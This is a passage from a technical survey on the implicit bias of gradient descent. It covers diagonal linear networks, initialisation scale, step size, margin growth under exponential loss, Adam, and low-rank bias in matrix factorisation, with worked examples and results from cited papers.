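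The difference can be very large when the input's entries are similar in size. For the input (1.8, 2), the nearest fit has w₁ = 0.01 at α ≈ 0.01, while gradient flow reaches that value only at the α ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹² given earlier. In general, R_α approaches the ℓ1 norm at a polynomial rate in α, while Q approaches it only at a logarithmic rate. So even the weaker claim that gradient flow finds the fit nearest its starting point is false for this simple nonlinear parameterisation.

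### The shape of the initialisation

So far all parameters have started at the same value. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, let the two layers start at different values. Each weight is the difference of two products, and in both the first-layer factor starts at a and the second-layer factor at b. They prove that the end point still minimises Q, with α² replaced by the average (a² + b²)/2.

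The product ab alone therefore doesn't determine the regime. If a starts at 1.41 and b at 0.01, their product is 0.014, but the average of a² and b² is about 1, and the run on the input (1, 2) ends at (0.92, 2.04). A balanced start with the same product ends at (0.18, 2.41). Azulay and colleagues found the same pattern in a sparse regression with 100 examples and 1,000 weights, 5 of them nonzero. With very unbalanced layers, the solution stayed near the kernel regime even when the product was very small. They recommend balanced layers, which common initialisation schemes roughly provide.

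The starting values can also differ between coordinates. If the i-th pair starts at αsᵢ, with fixed sᵢ, Woodworth and colleagues show that large α leads to a weighted ℓ2 norm, with weights 1/sᵢ², while small α leads to the plain ℓ1 norm regardless of the sᵢ. The small-α result holds only because all the starting values shrink at the same rate. If the i-th pair instead starts at its own small value αᵢ, then Q is approximately proportional to Σ ln(1/αᵢ)|wᵢ|, as Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) point out in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*. This weighting can change which fit gradient descent reaches. On the input (1, 2), starting the first pair at 0.1 and the second at 0.0001 leads to about (4.995, 0.002). All parameters start small, but the run ends close to (5, 0), whose ℓ1 norm is twice the minimum.

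The norm also depends on the architecture. For a fully connected two-layer linear network, Azulay and colleagues prove that gradient flow from a vanishingly small nonzero initialisation ends at the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm of w, provided it reaches zero loss. This fit also minimises the ℓ2 norm of the network's parameters. Gradient flow on this network isn't mirror descent, so they first rescale time, which changes how fast the flow moves but not where it ends. For a single hidden unit with balanced layers, a large initialisation puts training in the kernel regime, where the distance from the start depends on the starting direction.

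### More than two layers

With three or more layers, gradient descent doesn't reach the minimum parameter norm even as the initialisation shrinks to zero. For w = u^D − v^D with every parameter starting at α, Woodworth and colleagues prove that the end point tends to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm of w as α goes to 0, for every D ≥ 3 as well as for D = 2. Minimising the ℓ2 norm of the parameters would instead mean minimising the sum of |wᵢ|^(2/D).

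Two examples and three weights are enough to distinguish the two. Let D = 3, and let the inputs be (1, 1.2, 1.2) with target 3 and (0, 1, −1) with target 0. The weight vectors that fit both examples are (3 − 2.4s, s, s) for any real s.

| Fit | ℓ1 norm of w | Smallest squared parameter norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.25, 1.25) | 2.5 | 2.32 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.08 |

When every uᵢ starts at the same tiny value α, gradient flow ends near (0, 1.25, 1.25). Each 1/uᵢ starts at 1/α and falls at a rate proportional to the i-th entry of the first input. When 1/u₂ and 1/u₃ have almost reached zero, 1/u₁ has fallen by only five sixths, so u₁ stays below about 6α. The order in which the weights grow determines the fit here, and the parameter norm has no direct effect.

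With three layers, the solution approaches the ℓ1 limit much faster as α shrinks. Woodworth and colleagues show that a polynomially small α suffices when D ≥ 3, so near-optimal sparse regression is possible at reasonable initialisation scales.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extend this to deep networks whose layers start with different values, all multiplied by a common factor that goes to zero. In the limit, the end point minimises

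Σᵢ (tᵢ⁺ wᵢ⁺ + tᵢ⁻ wᵢ⁻),

where wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of wᵢ. The coefficients tᵢ⁺ and tᵢ⁻ depend on the starting direction, and for three or more layers they don't become equal as the start shrinks.

In their explanation, the time a weight takes to grow is a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends only on where the coordinate's parameters start, and the speed is the correlation between that input and the current errors. The coordinate with the shortest time grows first and reduces the error while the others remain near zero, and then the process repeats with the remaining errors. With three layers that start at nearly the same positive size a, the distance to a positive weight is about 1/a. For the input (1, 2) and starting sizes a₁ and a₂, multiplying each weight by its distance gives 5/a₁ for the fit (5, 0) and 2.5/a₂ for the fit (0, 2.5),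 so gradient descent selects the first if a₁ is more than twice a₂. The same factor of 2 separated the two KKT points in the three-layer example with exponential loss.

### Step size and noise

All of these results are for infinitely small steps. In linear regression the step size doesn't affect the end point, but here it does, because gradient flow keeps uᵢvᵢ at α² and a finite step does not. One step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2η(Xᵀr)ᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2η(Xᵀr)ᵢ, so it multiplies their product by

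1 − 4η²(Xᵀr)ᵢ².

Even and colleagues prove that if gradient descent and SGD converge to a perfect fit, they end at approximately the fit with the smallest Q, with the shrunken products replacing α² as the starting scale. The total shrinkage grows with the step size. For Gaussian inputs, it grows in proportion to the step size divided by the batch size.

A smaller effective initialisation does not always bring the fit closer to the minimum ℓ1 norm, because the coordinates shrink by different amounts. On the input (1, 2) with α = 0.1, gradient descent with η = 0.02 lowers the first product from 0.01 to 0.0076 and the second from 0.01 to 0.0031. This raises the penalty on w₂ relative to that on w₁, and the run ends at (0.19, 2.41), farther from the minimum ℓ1 norm solution (0, 2.5) than where gradient flow ends.

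In a regression with 20 examples and 30 weights, 3 of them nonzero, Even and colleagues found that larger steps lowered the test loss of SGD but raised that of gradient descent. They trace the difference to the first few steps. The full gradient at the start is large mainly for the truly nonzero weights, so full-batch steps penalise exactly those weights. Single-example gradients are roughly equally large in all coordinates, so SGD shrinks all products about evenly and moves toward the plain ℓ1 norm. The explanation assumes Gaussian data with noiseless targets and relies partly on the empirical observation that the early gradients largely determine the total.

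Gradient descent cannot settle at the sparse fit if its steps are too large for the curvature there. On the input (1, 2), the curvature at a fit with positive weights is at least 4(5 + 2w₂), which is 40 at (0, 2.5). Steps larger than 2/40 = 0.05 therefore overshoot near that point, and with η = 0.06 the run can settle only where w₂ ≤ 1.67. In experiments by Even and colleagues, runs with such large steps oscillated in the coordinates of the sparse solution and drifted toward flatter fits, while the true weights shrank.

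Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, had earlier studied a continuous-time model of SGD that adds noise to gradient flow. They prove that its solution always generalises better than gradient flow's, and that the advantage is larger when the training loss falls more slowly. The results of Even and colleagues are consistent with this, since the products keep shrinking while the errors persist.

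Ordinary gradient steps become smaller as the errors vanish, which limits the total shrinkage. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, removes this limit by dividing each gradient by its length. His simplest example fits a single weight, written as ab, to the target 1. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², but normalised steps shrink it. This quantity corresponds to uv in the notation above, because ab = u² − v² when u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2. If the step sizes start small enough and fall no faster than 1/√k, where k is the step number, the run almost surely converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). These are the two perfect fits with the smallest parameter norm, and reaching them does not require a small initialisation.

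## Logistic training stopped at a finite loss

In the diagonal network under squared loss, the initialisation scale α determines which norm of w the end point minimises. Under the exponential loss, two results about the same network seem to contradict each other, and Moroshko and colleagues worked out when each applies. The KKT theorem for homogeneous networks implies that infinite training leads to a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem whatever α is, which for two layers normally means the largest ℓ1 margin. But Chizat and colleagues proved that a large α puts the network in the kernel regime under this loss too, and there it maximises the ℓ2 margin.

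### The order of the limits

The kernel result holds as α goes to infinity at a fixed training time, whereas the KKT theorem holds as training time goes to infinity at a fixed α. However large α is, a run eventually outlasts the period that the kernel result describes.

Under squared loss, the order of the two limits doesn't matter. A perfect fit requires the predictions to change by a fixed amount, say from 0 to 5, and larger initial parameters have to move less to produce that change. Under the exponential loss, reaching a loss of ε takes a margin of about log(1/ε), which grows without bound as ε goes to 0. A D-layer diagonal network initialized at α can change its output by an amount of order α^D only if its parameters change by a sizeable fraction of α. So the linear approximation around the initialization fails once log(1/ε) is comparable to α^D.

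Moroshko and colleagues therefore track the loss instead of the time, and ask which classifier results when α grows and ε shrinks together.

### One example in closed form

Take w = u² − v² with every parameter starting at α, and the single signed point (1, 2). The solution of the flow under squared loss carries over, except that the accumulated pull of the example replaces the accumulated error:

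w₁ = 2α² sinh s and w₂ = 2α² sinh 2s,

where s grows from 0 to infinity during training. The ratio w₂/w₁ is 2 cosh s. It starts at 2, which is the ℓ2 max-margin direction (1, 2), and grows without bound, so the direction tends to (0, 1), which has the largest ℓ1 margin. The exponential loss ε satisfies

log(1/ε) = w₁ + 2w₂ = 2α²(sinh s + 2 sinh 2s).

The direction therefore depends only on log(1/ε)/α².

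| α | Loss when w₂/w₁ reaches 2.2 | Loss when w₂/w₁ reaches 20 | w₂/w₁ at a loss of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻²¹⁵ | 10^(−35,434) | 2.0003 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 10⁻³⁵⁴ | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.0003 | 30 |

All three runs have the same limit, but at a loss of 10⁻⁸ the run from α = 10 gives the ℓ2 answer, the run from α = 0.1 is close to the ℓ1 answer, and the run from α = 1 is close to neither.

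### The theorem for any depth

For the network w = u^D − v^D and any separable dataset, Moroshko and colleagues let α go to infinity and stop each run at a loss ε that depends on α. They then divide the weights by the smallest margin and look at the limit:

- If log(1/ε) is much smaller than α^D, the limit is the ℓ2 max-margin classifier.
- If α^D/log(1/ε) tends to a positive number μ, the limit minimises Q among the classifiers with margins of at least 1. Q is the function from the squared-loss results, with μ in place of α^D.
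- If log(1/ε) is much larger than α^D, the limit is the ℓ1 max-margin classifier.

Only the ℓ2 case holds without a further condition on the data.

μ replaces α^D because the model is homogeneous. Dividing the scores by the margin log(1/ε) is the same as dividing every parameter by (log(1/ε))^(1/D), which changes the initialization scale from α to α/(log(1/ε))^(1/D). Training longer under the exponential loss therefore has the same effect as starting from a smaller initialization under squared loss.

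Gradient flow on the two-layer network is mirror flow with potential Q. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data* (2024) proves that mirror flow converges to the max-margin classifier for a norm that depends only on the potential's shape at infinity. Far from the origin, Q has the shape of the ℓ1 norm for every α, so the limiting classifier does not depend on α. But with a larger α, the weights must travel farther before this shape appears. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that when two potentials have the same limiting classifier, one can take exponentially longer than the other to converge to it.

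### Support vectors that change

In the Q and ℓ1 cases, every example that is not a support vector of the limiting classifier must have a margin exceeding the smallest margin by a fixed factor greater than 1. This condition must hold from some moment in the kernel phase until the run stops.

The proof shows why this matters. In the two-layer case the rescaled weights are

ŵᵢ = 2μ sinh((Xᵀν)ᵢ),

where the rows of X are the signed points and νₙ is proportional to the total pull of example n over the whole run. This is the KKT condition for minimising Q, provided that νₙ is zero for every example that is not a support vector. If the condition holds, the pull of those examples dies out so early that their νₙ vanishes as α grows. But if an example was a support vector for a long stretch in the middle of the run, its accumulated pull remains in the weights, and the limit need not minimise Q.

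With three or more layers, the condition can't hold for every dataset. Infinite training leads to a stationary point of the problem with exponent 2/D, whereas the theorem gives the ℓ1 solution. Both can be true only if the ℓ1 solution is also a stationary point of the 2/D problem, and for many datasets it is not. On such data, three-layer runs from a large α first approached the ℓ2 solution, then stayed near the path of Q-minimisers for a while, and finally turned toward the ℓ2/3 solution, while the path continued to the ℓ1 solution.

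In ten dimensions, the outcome depended on the data. With ten random points, Moroshko and colleagues found many local minima of the ℓ2/3 problem, and the initialization scale α influenced which one a run reached. With four points that shared one strong coordinate and differed only in noise, the ℓ1 and ℓ2/3 problems had the same solution, and runs from a large initialization reached it.

### How small the loss has to be

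Most of the simulations use three data points in three dimensions, so the direction of w is a point on a sphere. Under plain gradient descent the loss falls roughly like 1/t, so reaching a loss of 10⁻⁴³⁴ would take more than 10⁴⁰⁰ steps of ordinary size. Moroshko and colleagues instead divide each gradient by the current loss, and keep the steps below 0.001 so that the path stays close to gradient flow. They compute the quotient from the differences between the margins, so the computer never has to store the loss.

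On a dataset whose support vectors don't change, the runs from α = 100 and α = 10,000 matched the theorem. They moved first toward the average of the signed points, then to the ℓ2 solution, and then along the path of Q-minimisers to the ℓ1 solution. Runs with smaller α moved more directly to the ℓ1 solution.

To find the loss at each stage, one can invert the definition of μ, which for two layers gives ε = exp(−α²/μ). The runs had just left the ℓ2 solution at μ = 0.5 and were close to the ℓ1 solution at μ = 0.001. For α = 100, leaving the ℓ2 solution therefore takes a loss of

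exp(−10,000/0.5) = e^(−20,000) ≈ 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶,

which Moroshko and colleagues round to 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Coming close to the ℓ1 solution takes e^(−10,000,000), a decimal with more than four million zeros. Even for α = 1 it takes e^(−1000) ≈ 10⁻⁴³⁴.

On one other dataset, several classifiers shared the largest ℓ1 margin, and α affected which of them training selected, even in the limit. A large α led to the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and a small α to the one with the largest. On another dataset, the support vectors changed at μ ≈ 0.04, and even runs with very large α did not follow the whole path of Q-minimisers. It is not known whether runs with a still larger α would.

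### Smaller starts and deeper networks

Runs with a smaller initialization scale α get close to the ℓ1 solution at a higher loss. In the simulations, the log(1/ε) needed to come within 5% of the smallest ℓ1 norm was proportional to α^D, even for small α, so reducing α^D by a factor of ten divides the required log(1/ε) by ten. On one of the datasets, a run from α = 0.001 was already close to the ℓ1 solution at a loss of 0.9.

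Deeper networks also get close to the ℓ1 limit at a larger loss. On the signed point (1, 2) with α = 1, a three-layer network reaches w₂/w₁ = 20 at a loss of 10⁻⁶⁹, whereas a two-layer network reaches it only at 10⁻³⁵⁴. In general, approximating the ℓ1 limit to within δ requires a loss ε with log(1/ε) of order α²e^(1/δ) for two layers, but only α^D times a polynomial in 1/δ for D > 2 layers.

As under squared loss, parameters that start very close to zero take a long time to grow. In the example, u₂ initially grows according to du₂/dt = 2D·u₂^(D−1). Starting from α = 0.01, it takes about 1.2 units of time to reach order 1 with two layers, 17 with three and 6 × 10¹³ with ten. So depth lowers the accuracy that training needs, but it can make a very small initialization impractical.

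*The Accuracy Well* (2026) describes classifiers trained from very small weights whose accuracy rose quickly, fell sharply and recovered only much later. This pattern appeared in both training and test accuracy for deep linear networks, ReLU networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and it persisted across different losses and optimisers.

### Ordinary networks after they fit the data

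The exponents above are not predictions for real networks, because a diagonal network computes only linear functions, all its parameters start at the same value, and the theory assumes infinitely small steps. The simulations do show that a theorem about infinite training can fail to describe any run that stops at an attainable loss, even in a problem with three data points. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) lists large learning rates, gradient noise and weight decay among the other ways real training can leave the kernel regime.

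Measurements in real networks also show slow change after fitting. For the MNIST network that Lyu and Li trained with increasing step sizes, the table gives the margin divided by the product of the layers' norms:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

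The network had fitted every training image by epoch 38, but its margin then grew another 21-fold. Stopping training at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ can thus leave a network's margin far below the largest it could reach. On this task, accuracy fell slightly as the margin rose.

On other tasks, the point at which training stops matters a great deal. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer ReLU network to add numbers modulo 97, using 40% of all pairs as training data. Without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the parameters at every step), the network fitted the training pairs quickly, but its test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% only between t = 10¹⁰⁰ and t = 10^(10,000), where t is the sum of all step sizes. Reaching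 such times required a learning rate that grew as the loss fell.

With weight decay, training leaves the kernel classifier far sooner. If the penalty coefficient is λ, starting parameters of scale α shrink like αe^(−λt), so a large initialization stops mattering at about t = (1/λ) ln α. For smooth homogeneous networks, Lyu, Jin and colleagues prove that the classifier is still the kernel one just before this time and is near a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem soon after. With α = 100 and λ = 0.0001, the switch comes at t ≈ 46,000.

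The switch can raise or lower test accuracy. In a diagonal network on data whose labels depended on 3 of 100,000 coordinates, test accuracy jumped to 100%. On data with a large ℓ2 margin, it fell from 100% to nearly 50%.

### The limits of computer arithmetic

Most training software can't compute losses as small as those in these theorems. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, point out that the standard code adds 1 to e^(−m), where m is the margin. The sum rounds to 1 once m exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 36.7 in 64-bit. The loss and the gradient for the correct class then become zero, while the gradients for the other classes do not. In the two-weight example with α = 1, w₂/w₁ is only 3.1 at a margin of 16.6.

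This rounding can stop a network from generalising. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that networks without weight decay grokked on standard tasks once the researchers computed the probabilities in 64-bit precision or with a modified formula.

Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss so that its gradients stay accurate up to a margin of about 88, then trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a variant of Adam. With weight decay, the margins levelled off near ln(1/c), where c is the small constant in the optimiser's divisor. The usual c = 10⁻⁸ gives a margin of 18.4 and a loss of about 10⁻⁸, so training such a run for longer doesn't bring it closer to the infinite-time limit. Without weight decay, the margins kept climbing.

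### Adam reaches small losses but has no fixed norm

If c is zero and the arithmetic is exact, Adam reaches extremely small losses much faster than gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, prove that when the loss tends to zero with a positive normalised margin, it falls roughly like β₂^(t/2), where β₂ sets how slowly past squared gradients decay in Adam's running average. This holds for a wide range of learning-rate schedules, including a constant rate. At the common value β₂ = 0.999, the loss would reach 10⁻⁴³⁴ after about two million steps.

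The result that Adam is biased toward the ℓ∞ margin assumes a learning rate that shrinks quickly. Gronich and Vardi prove that with a constant rate and more than two layers, no single norm describes the limit. They construct deep linear networks in which the limiting direction depends on the initialisation, and show that no nonconstant convex function of the parameters can replace the norm in the KKT problem.

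The gradients eventually become so small that they barely add to Adam's running average of their squares. The divisors computed from that average then all shrink at the same rate, so their ratios stop changing. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner, and the limit is a KKT point for a weighted ℓ2 norm. The norm's weights depend on the gradients earlier in the run, so two runs on the same data can minimise different norms.

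## Matrix factorisation under squared loss: low rank instead of low norm

In a diagonal network, the weights interact only through the errors, and gradient flow converges to the fit with the smallest Q. When the layers are full matrices, their directions also change during training, and on some problems gradient flow moves towards a fit that does not minimise any norm.

Matrix completion is the standard test problem. Some entries of a matrix are known, such as users' ratings of films, and the task is to predict the others. The model is W = AB, a two-layer linear network with several outputs, where A and B are large enough for the product to be any matrix. Gradient descent trains A and B on the squared errors at the known entries, and the missing entries are the test set.

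In gradient descent on W itself, the gradient for the missing entries is zero, so a run from zero leaves them at zero. This gives the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm (the ℓ2 norm of all entries). Woodworth and colleagues note that the factorised model also fills in zeros in the kernel regime if the rows of each starting factor are orthogonal, whereas from a small start it fills in more useful values.

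### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The smallest squared parameter norm that can produce W is twice the nuclear norm of W, so if gradient descent minimises the parameter norm here, it finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied this for X = UUᵀ, which is positive semidefinite (symmetric with no negative eigenvalues). The nuclear norm of such a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals ‖U‖². Gradient flow starts at αX₀ for a fixed full-rank X₀ and runs to convergence, and then α goes to 0. They conjectured that if the limit exists and fits the data, it has the smallest nuclear norm of any positive semidefinite fit. The problem W = AB is a special case, with W as the upper-right block of a larger symmetric matrix.

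Their evidence was mostly numerical. In one experiment, they took 300 random weighted sums of the entries of a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2, which has 1,275 free entries. Gradient descent with a small start and small steps recovered the matrix well, although nothing limited the rank of U. On 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the results were:

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
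| Explicit minimisation of the nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gradient descent on the factors reached a nuclear norm within 6% of the minimum, and its test error was lower than that of the solution with the minimum nuclear norm. A grid search also covered up to 150,000 symmetric 3-by-3 problems with four known entries. From very small initialisations, the nuclear norm never exceeded the minimum by more than numerical error could explain.

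Some of the larger experiments had a visible gap. Gunasekar and colleagues listed three possible reasons: the initialisation was not small enough, the numerical solution of the gradient flow was inaccurate, or the conjecture needed weakening.

### Where the conjecture holds

Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of X, and the weights form a symmetric matrix Aᵢ. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for runs that start at αI, where I is the identity matrix, when all the Aᵢ commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ. The flow then has the solution

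X(t) = e^(S(t)) X(0) e^(S(t)),

where S(t) is a weighted sum of the Aᵢ. Commuting symmetric matrices share their eigenvectors, so X keeps those eigenvectors throughout and only its eigenvalues change. The eigenvalues behave like the weights of a diagonal network, whose ℓ1 norm is the nuclear norm of X.

This formula fails when the matrices don't commute, because e^A e^B no longer equals e^(A+B). A path that alternates between small steps along A₁ and A₂ can then drift in directions that no weighted sum of the measurements produces. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the errors to change too smoothly during training for this drift to matter.

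Commuting measurements are rare in practice. Chou and colleagues point out that at most d linearly independent d-by-d matrices of this kind can commute, but recovering even a rank-1 matrix takes at least 2d − 1 measurements.

For deeper products, the same theorem contradicts the minimum-norm claim. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to any number of layers N, and the limit still has the smallest nuclear norm. But the smallest squared parameter norm that produces a matrix W is N times the sum of σ^(2/N) over the singular values σ of W. In one of the paper's examples, training ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0. The matrix that also has 1 in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) fits the data too, and it has rank 1 and the same nuclear norm of 2. With three layers, the smallest squared parameter norm is 6 for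 the diagonal matrix and 4.76 for the rank-1 matrix.

The conjecture's conclusion also holds when there are enough random measurements. If the measurements approximately preserve the Frobenius norm of every low-rank matrix (the restricted isometry property), gradient descent on a two-layer factorisation comes close to the true matrix from a small random start. According to Chou and colleagues, the known proofs need on the order of κ⁶r²d random Gaussian measurements for a d-by-d matrix of rank r, where κ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. With that many measurements, the true matrix also has the smallest nuclear norm of any matrix that fits them, so the result is equally consistent with a preference for low nuclear norm and a preference for low rank.

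Ordinary regression with several outputs doesn't distinguish low rank from low norm either. The fit with the smallest Frobenius norm also has the smallest nuclear norm and the lowest rank, because adding a component orthogonal to the training inputs can never reduce a singular value. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) split the first layer of a two-layer linear network into a part U₁ in the span of the training inputs and a part U₂ orthogonal to them. Gradient flow never changes U₂. If U₂U₁ᵀ = 0 and U₂Vᵀ = 0 at the start, where V is the second layer, both products stay zero and the network ends at the minimum-norm regression solution, even without small initialisation. Wide networks with suitably scaled random weights approximately satisfy these conditions, and Min and colleagues bound their distance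 to that solution.

### How singular values grow

To tell the two preferences apart, Arora and colleagues completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from varying numbers of entries. With many entries, factorisations of every depth tested approached the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which was also the true matrix. With few entries, gradient descent found matrices with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank, defined below). These matrices were closer to the true matrix than the nuclear-norm minimiser was, and three-layer factorisations came closer than two-layer ones.

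They explained this with an equation for the singular values of W. It assumes a balanced start, which for two layers means AᵀA = BBᵀ, a condition that small random starts nearly satisfy. For a product of N matrices, each singular value σ, with singular vectors u and v, then follows

dσ/dt = −N σ^(2−2/N) · uᵀ∇L(W)v.

With N = 1 the speed doesn't depend on σ. With N = 2 it is proportional to σ, so under the same pull a singular value of 0.001 moves a thousand times more slowly than one of 1. With N = 3 it moves ten thousand times more slowly. Large singular values therefore grow while small ones hardly move, and gradient descent often fits the data before many singular values have grown.

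### A problem on which every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a 2-by-2 problem in which low norm and low rank conflict. The known entries are W₁₂ = 1, W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and the free entry x = W₁₁ can take any value. At x = 0 both singular values are 1, so the nuclear norm is 2, the smallest of any fit. As |x| grows, one singular value goes to infinity and the other to zero, so the matrix approaches rank 1 but never reaches it, because its determinant is always x·0 − 1·1 = −1.

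The determinant of W keeps its initial sign under gradient flow from a balanced start. By the equation above, a singular value slows down at least in proportion to its size as it approaches zero, so it never gets there. Suppose the determinant is positive at the start. Then

x·W₂₂ > W₁₂·W₂₁

for the entire run. If the loss ℓ is half the sum of the squared errors, each known entry is within s = √(2ℓ) of its target. The right side is then at least (1 − s)² once s < 1, and |W₂₂| is at most s, so

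|x| > (1 − s)²/s > 1/√(2ℓ) − 2.

At a loss of 10⁻⁶, |x| is more than 705.

Razin and Cohen prove this at every depth from two layers up and for every norm. For each one there are positive constants a and b such that

‖W‖ ≥ a/√ℓ − b

throughout training. For the nuclear norm, a is 0.71 and b is 8. The bound also covers quasi-norms, which satisfy only a weakened triangle inequality, so it also excludes the sums of σ^(2/N) that correspond to the parameter norm of deeper products.

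The rank behaves in the opposite way. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum. It is 2 for two equal singular values and 1 for a rank-1 matrix. During the run it is at most about 1 + 10√ℓ at loss ℓ, or 1.01 when ℓ = 10⁻⁶.

If the entries of the starting matrix are independent and symmetrically distributed around zero, its determinant is positive with probability one half, because flipping the signs of one row leaves the distribution unchanged and reverses the sign of the determinant. The same holds for products of such matrices. Shrinking the starting matrix doesn't change this sign, so a smaller initialisation doesn't make a positive determinant less likely. When the determinant is negative, gradient flow can end differently. For example, from a small multiple of the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), balanced gradient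 flow only rescales W and ends at the fit with nuclear norm 2.

These bounds describe what happens if the loss falls, but do not establish that it does. For two layers starting at αI, with α at most 1, Razin and Cohen prove that the loss goes to zero. The divergence is slow. Late in such a run W is nearly rank 1, and solving the flow for a rank-1 matrix gives x ≈ (6t)^(1/3), so x reaches 100 only at t ≈ 170,000. In their experiments with finite steps, |x| increased as the loss fell, as predicted, but in each run it eventually left the predicted curve and grew less from then on. Greater depth, smaller steps and smaller, balanced initialisations all strengthened the effect.

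### A counterexample with a finite answer

The conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues applies only if the limit exists, so a diverging run doesn't strictly refute it. Replacing the known 0 with a small number does refute it. If W₂₂ = 0.01, a fit with a non-negative determinant needs 0.01·x ≥ 1, so a run that starts with a positive determinant ends with x at least 100, even though a fit with nuclear norm 2 exists.

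*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that is essentially the same problem in symmetric form. The known entries of its 4-by-4 matrix are 1 at position (1, 3), R = 100 at positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), and the mirror images of these three. The upper-right 2-by-2 block then has rows (1, 100) and (100, ?), which is the problem above multiplied by 100, with the free entry in the opposite corner.

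| Fit | Rank | Nuclear norm | Prediction for entry (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 2 | 400 | 1 |
| End point of gradient flow as α → 0 | 1 | 20,002 | 10,000 |

Every positive semidefinite matrix that fits the data has a nuclear norm of at least 400, because the diagonal entries in rows 1 and 4 must add up to at least 2 · 100, and so must those in rows 2 and 3. Gradient flow from a tiny initialisation first grows along a single direction of the form (p, q, p, q). A vector of this form matches the known entries only if p² = 1 and pq = 100. Gradient flow therefore converges to (1, 100, 1, 100), whose outer product with itself fits the data exactly. The squared parameter norm at this point is about 50 times the minimum.

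The result holds in the limit α → 0, and α may have to be extremely small before a run comes close to that limit. With R = 100, the two leading eigenvalues of the matrix of known entries (with zeros elsewhere) are 100.5 and 99.5. If the run starts from αI, the second component has a size of about α^0.01 when the leading one reaches about 1. For the second to be a hundred times smaller, α would have to be about 10⁻²⁰⁰. So the example with R = 100 answers the mathematical question but is little help in predicting ordinary runs from αI. With R = 3, an α of about 10⁻⁷ is enough for the same separation, but the nuclear norms are then 20 and 12.

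### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues built their counterexample from a more general description of what gradient flow does from a tiny start. They call it greedy low-rank learning. For X = UUᵀ and a convex loss f(X), the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at X = 0, with no columns in U.
2. Compute −∇f(X), which for matrix completion holds the remaining errors at the known entries and zeros elsewhere. If it has no positive eigenvalue, X already minimises the loss, so stop.
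3. Otherwise add one column to U, a tiny multiple of the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns until it reaches a stationary point, then return to step 2.

The rank of X rises by at most one per round, and only when the current rank isn't enough to reach the minimum.

Gradient flow with a full-size U approximates this because, near zero, each component of U along an eigenvector of −∇f(0) grows like e^(μt), where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If the initialisation is small enough, the leading component is much larger than the rest by the time it affects the loss. The run then passes close to the best rank-1 solution, where the gradient is almost zero, and the next component takes a long time to grow.

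The case where all entries of the target are known can be solved exactly. If the target has eigenvalues μᵢ and the run starts at X = αI, μᵢ appears abruptly in X around time ln(1/α)/(2μᵢ). For eigenvalues 3 and 1 with α = 10⁻⁶, these times are 2.3 and 6.9, so X is close to a rank-1 matrix for much of the time between them.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the greedy algorithm through the first round, as long as the largest eigenvalue of −∇f(0) is positive and unique. If that round ends at a perfect fit, as in the 4-by-4 example, so does gradient flow. For later rounds they had to assume that the run approaches each intermediate point from a suitable direction, and they left it to future work to show that this is typical. In their experiments on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of the entries known, the path of gradient descent approached that of the greedy algorithm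 as the initialisation shrank.

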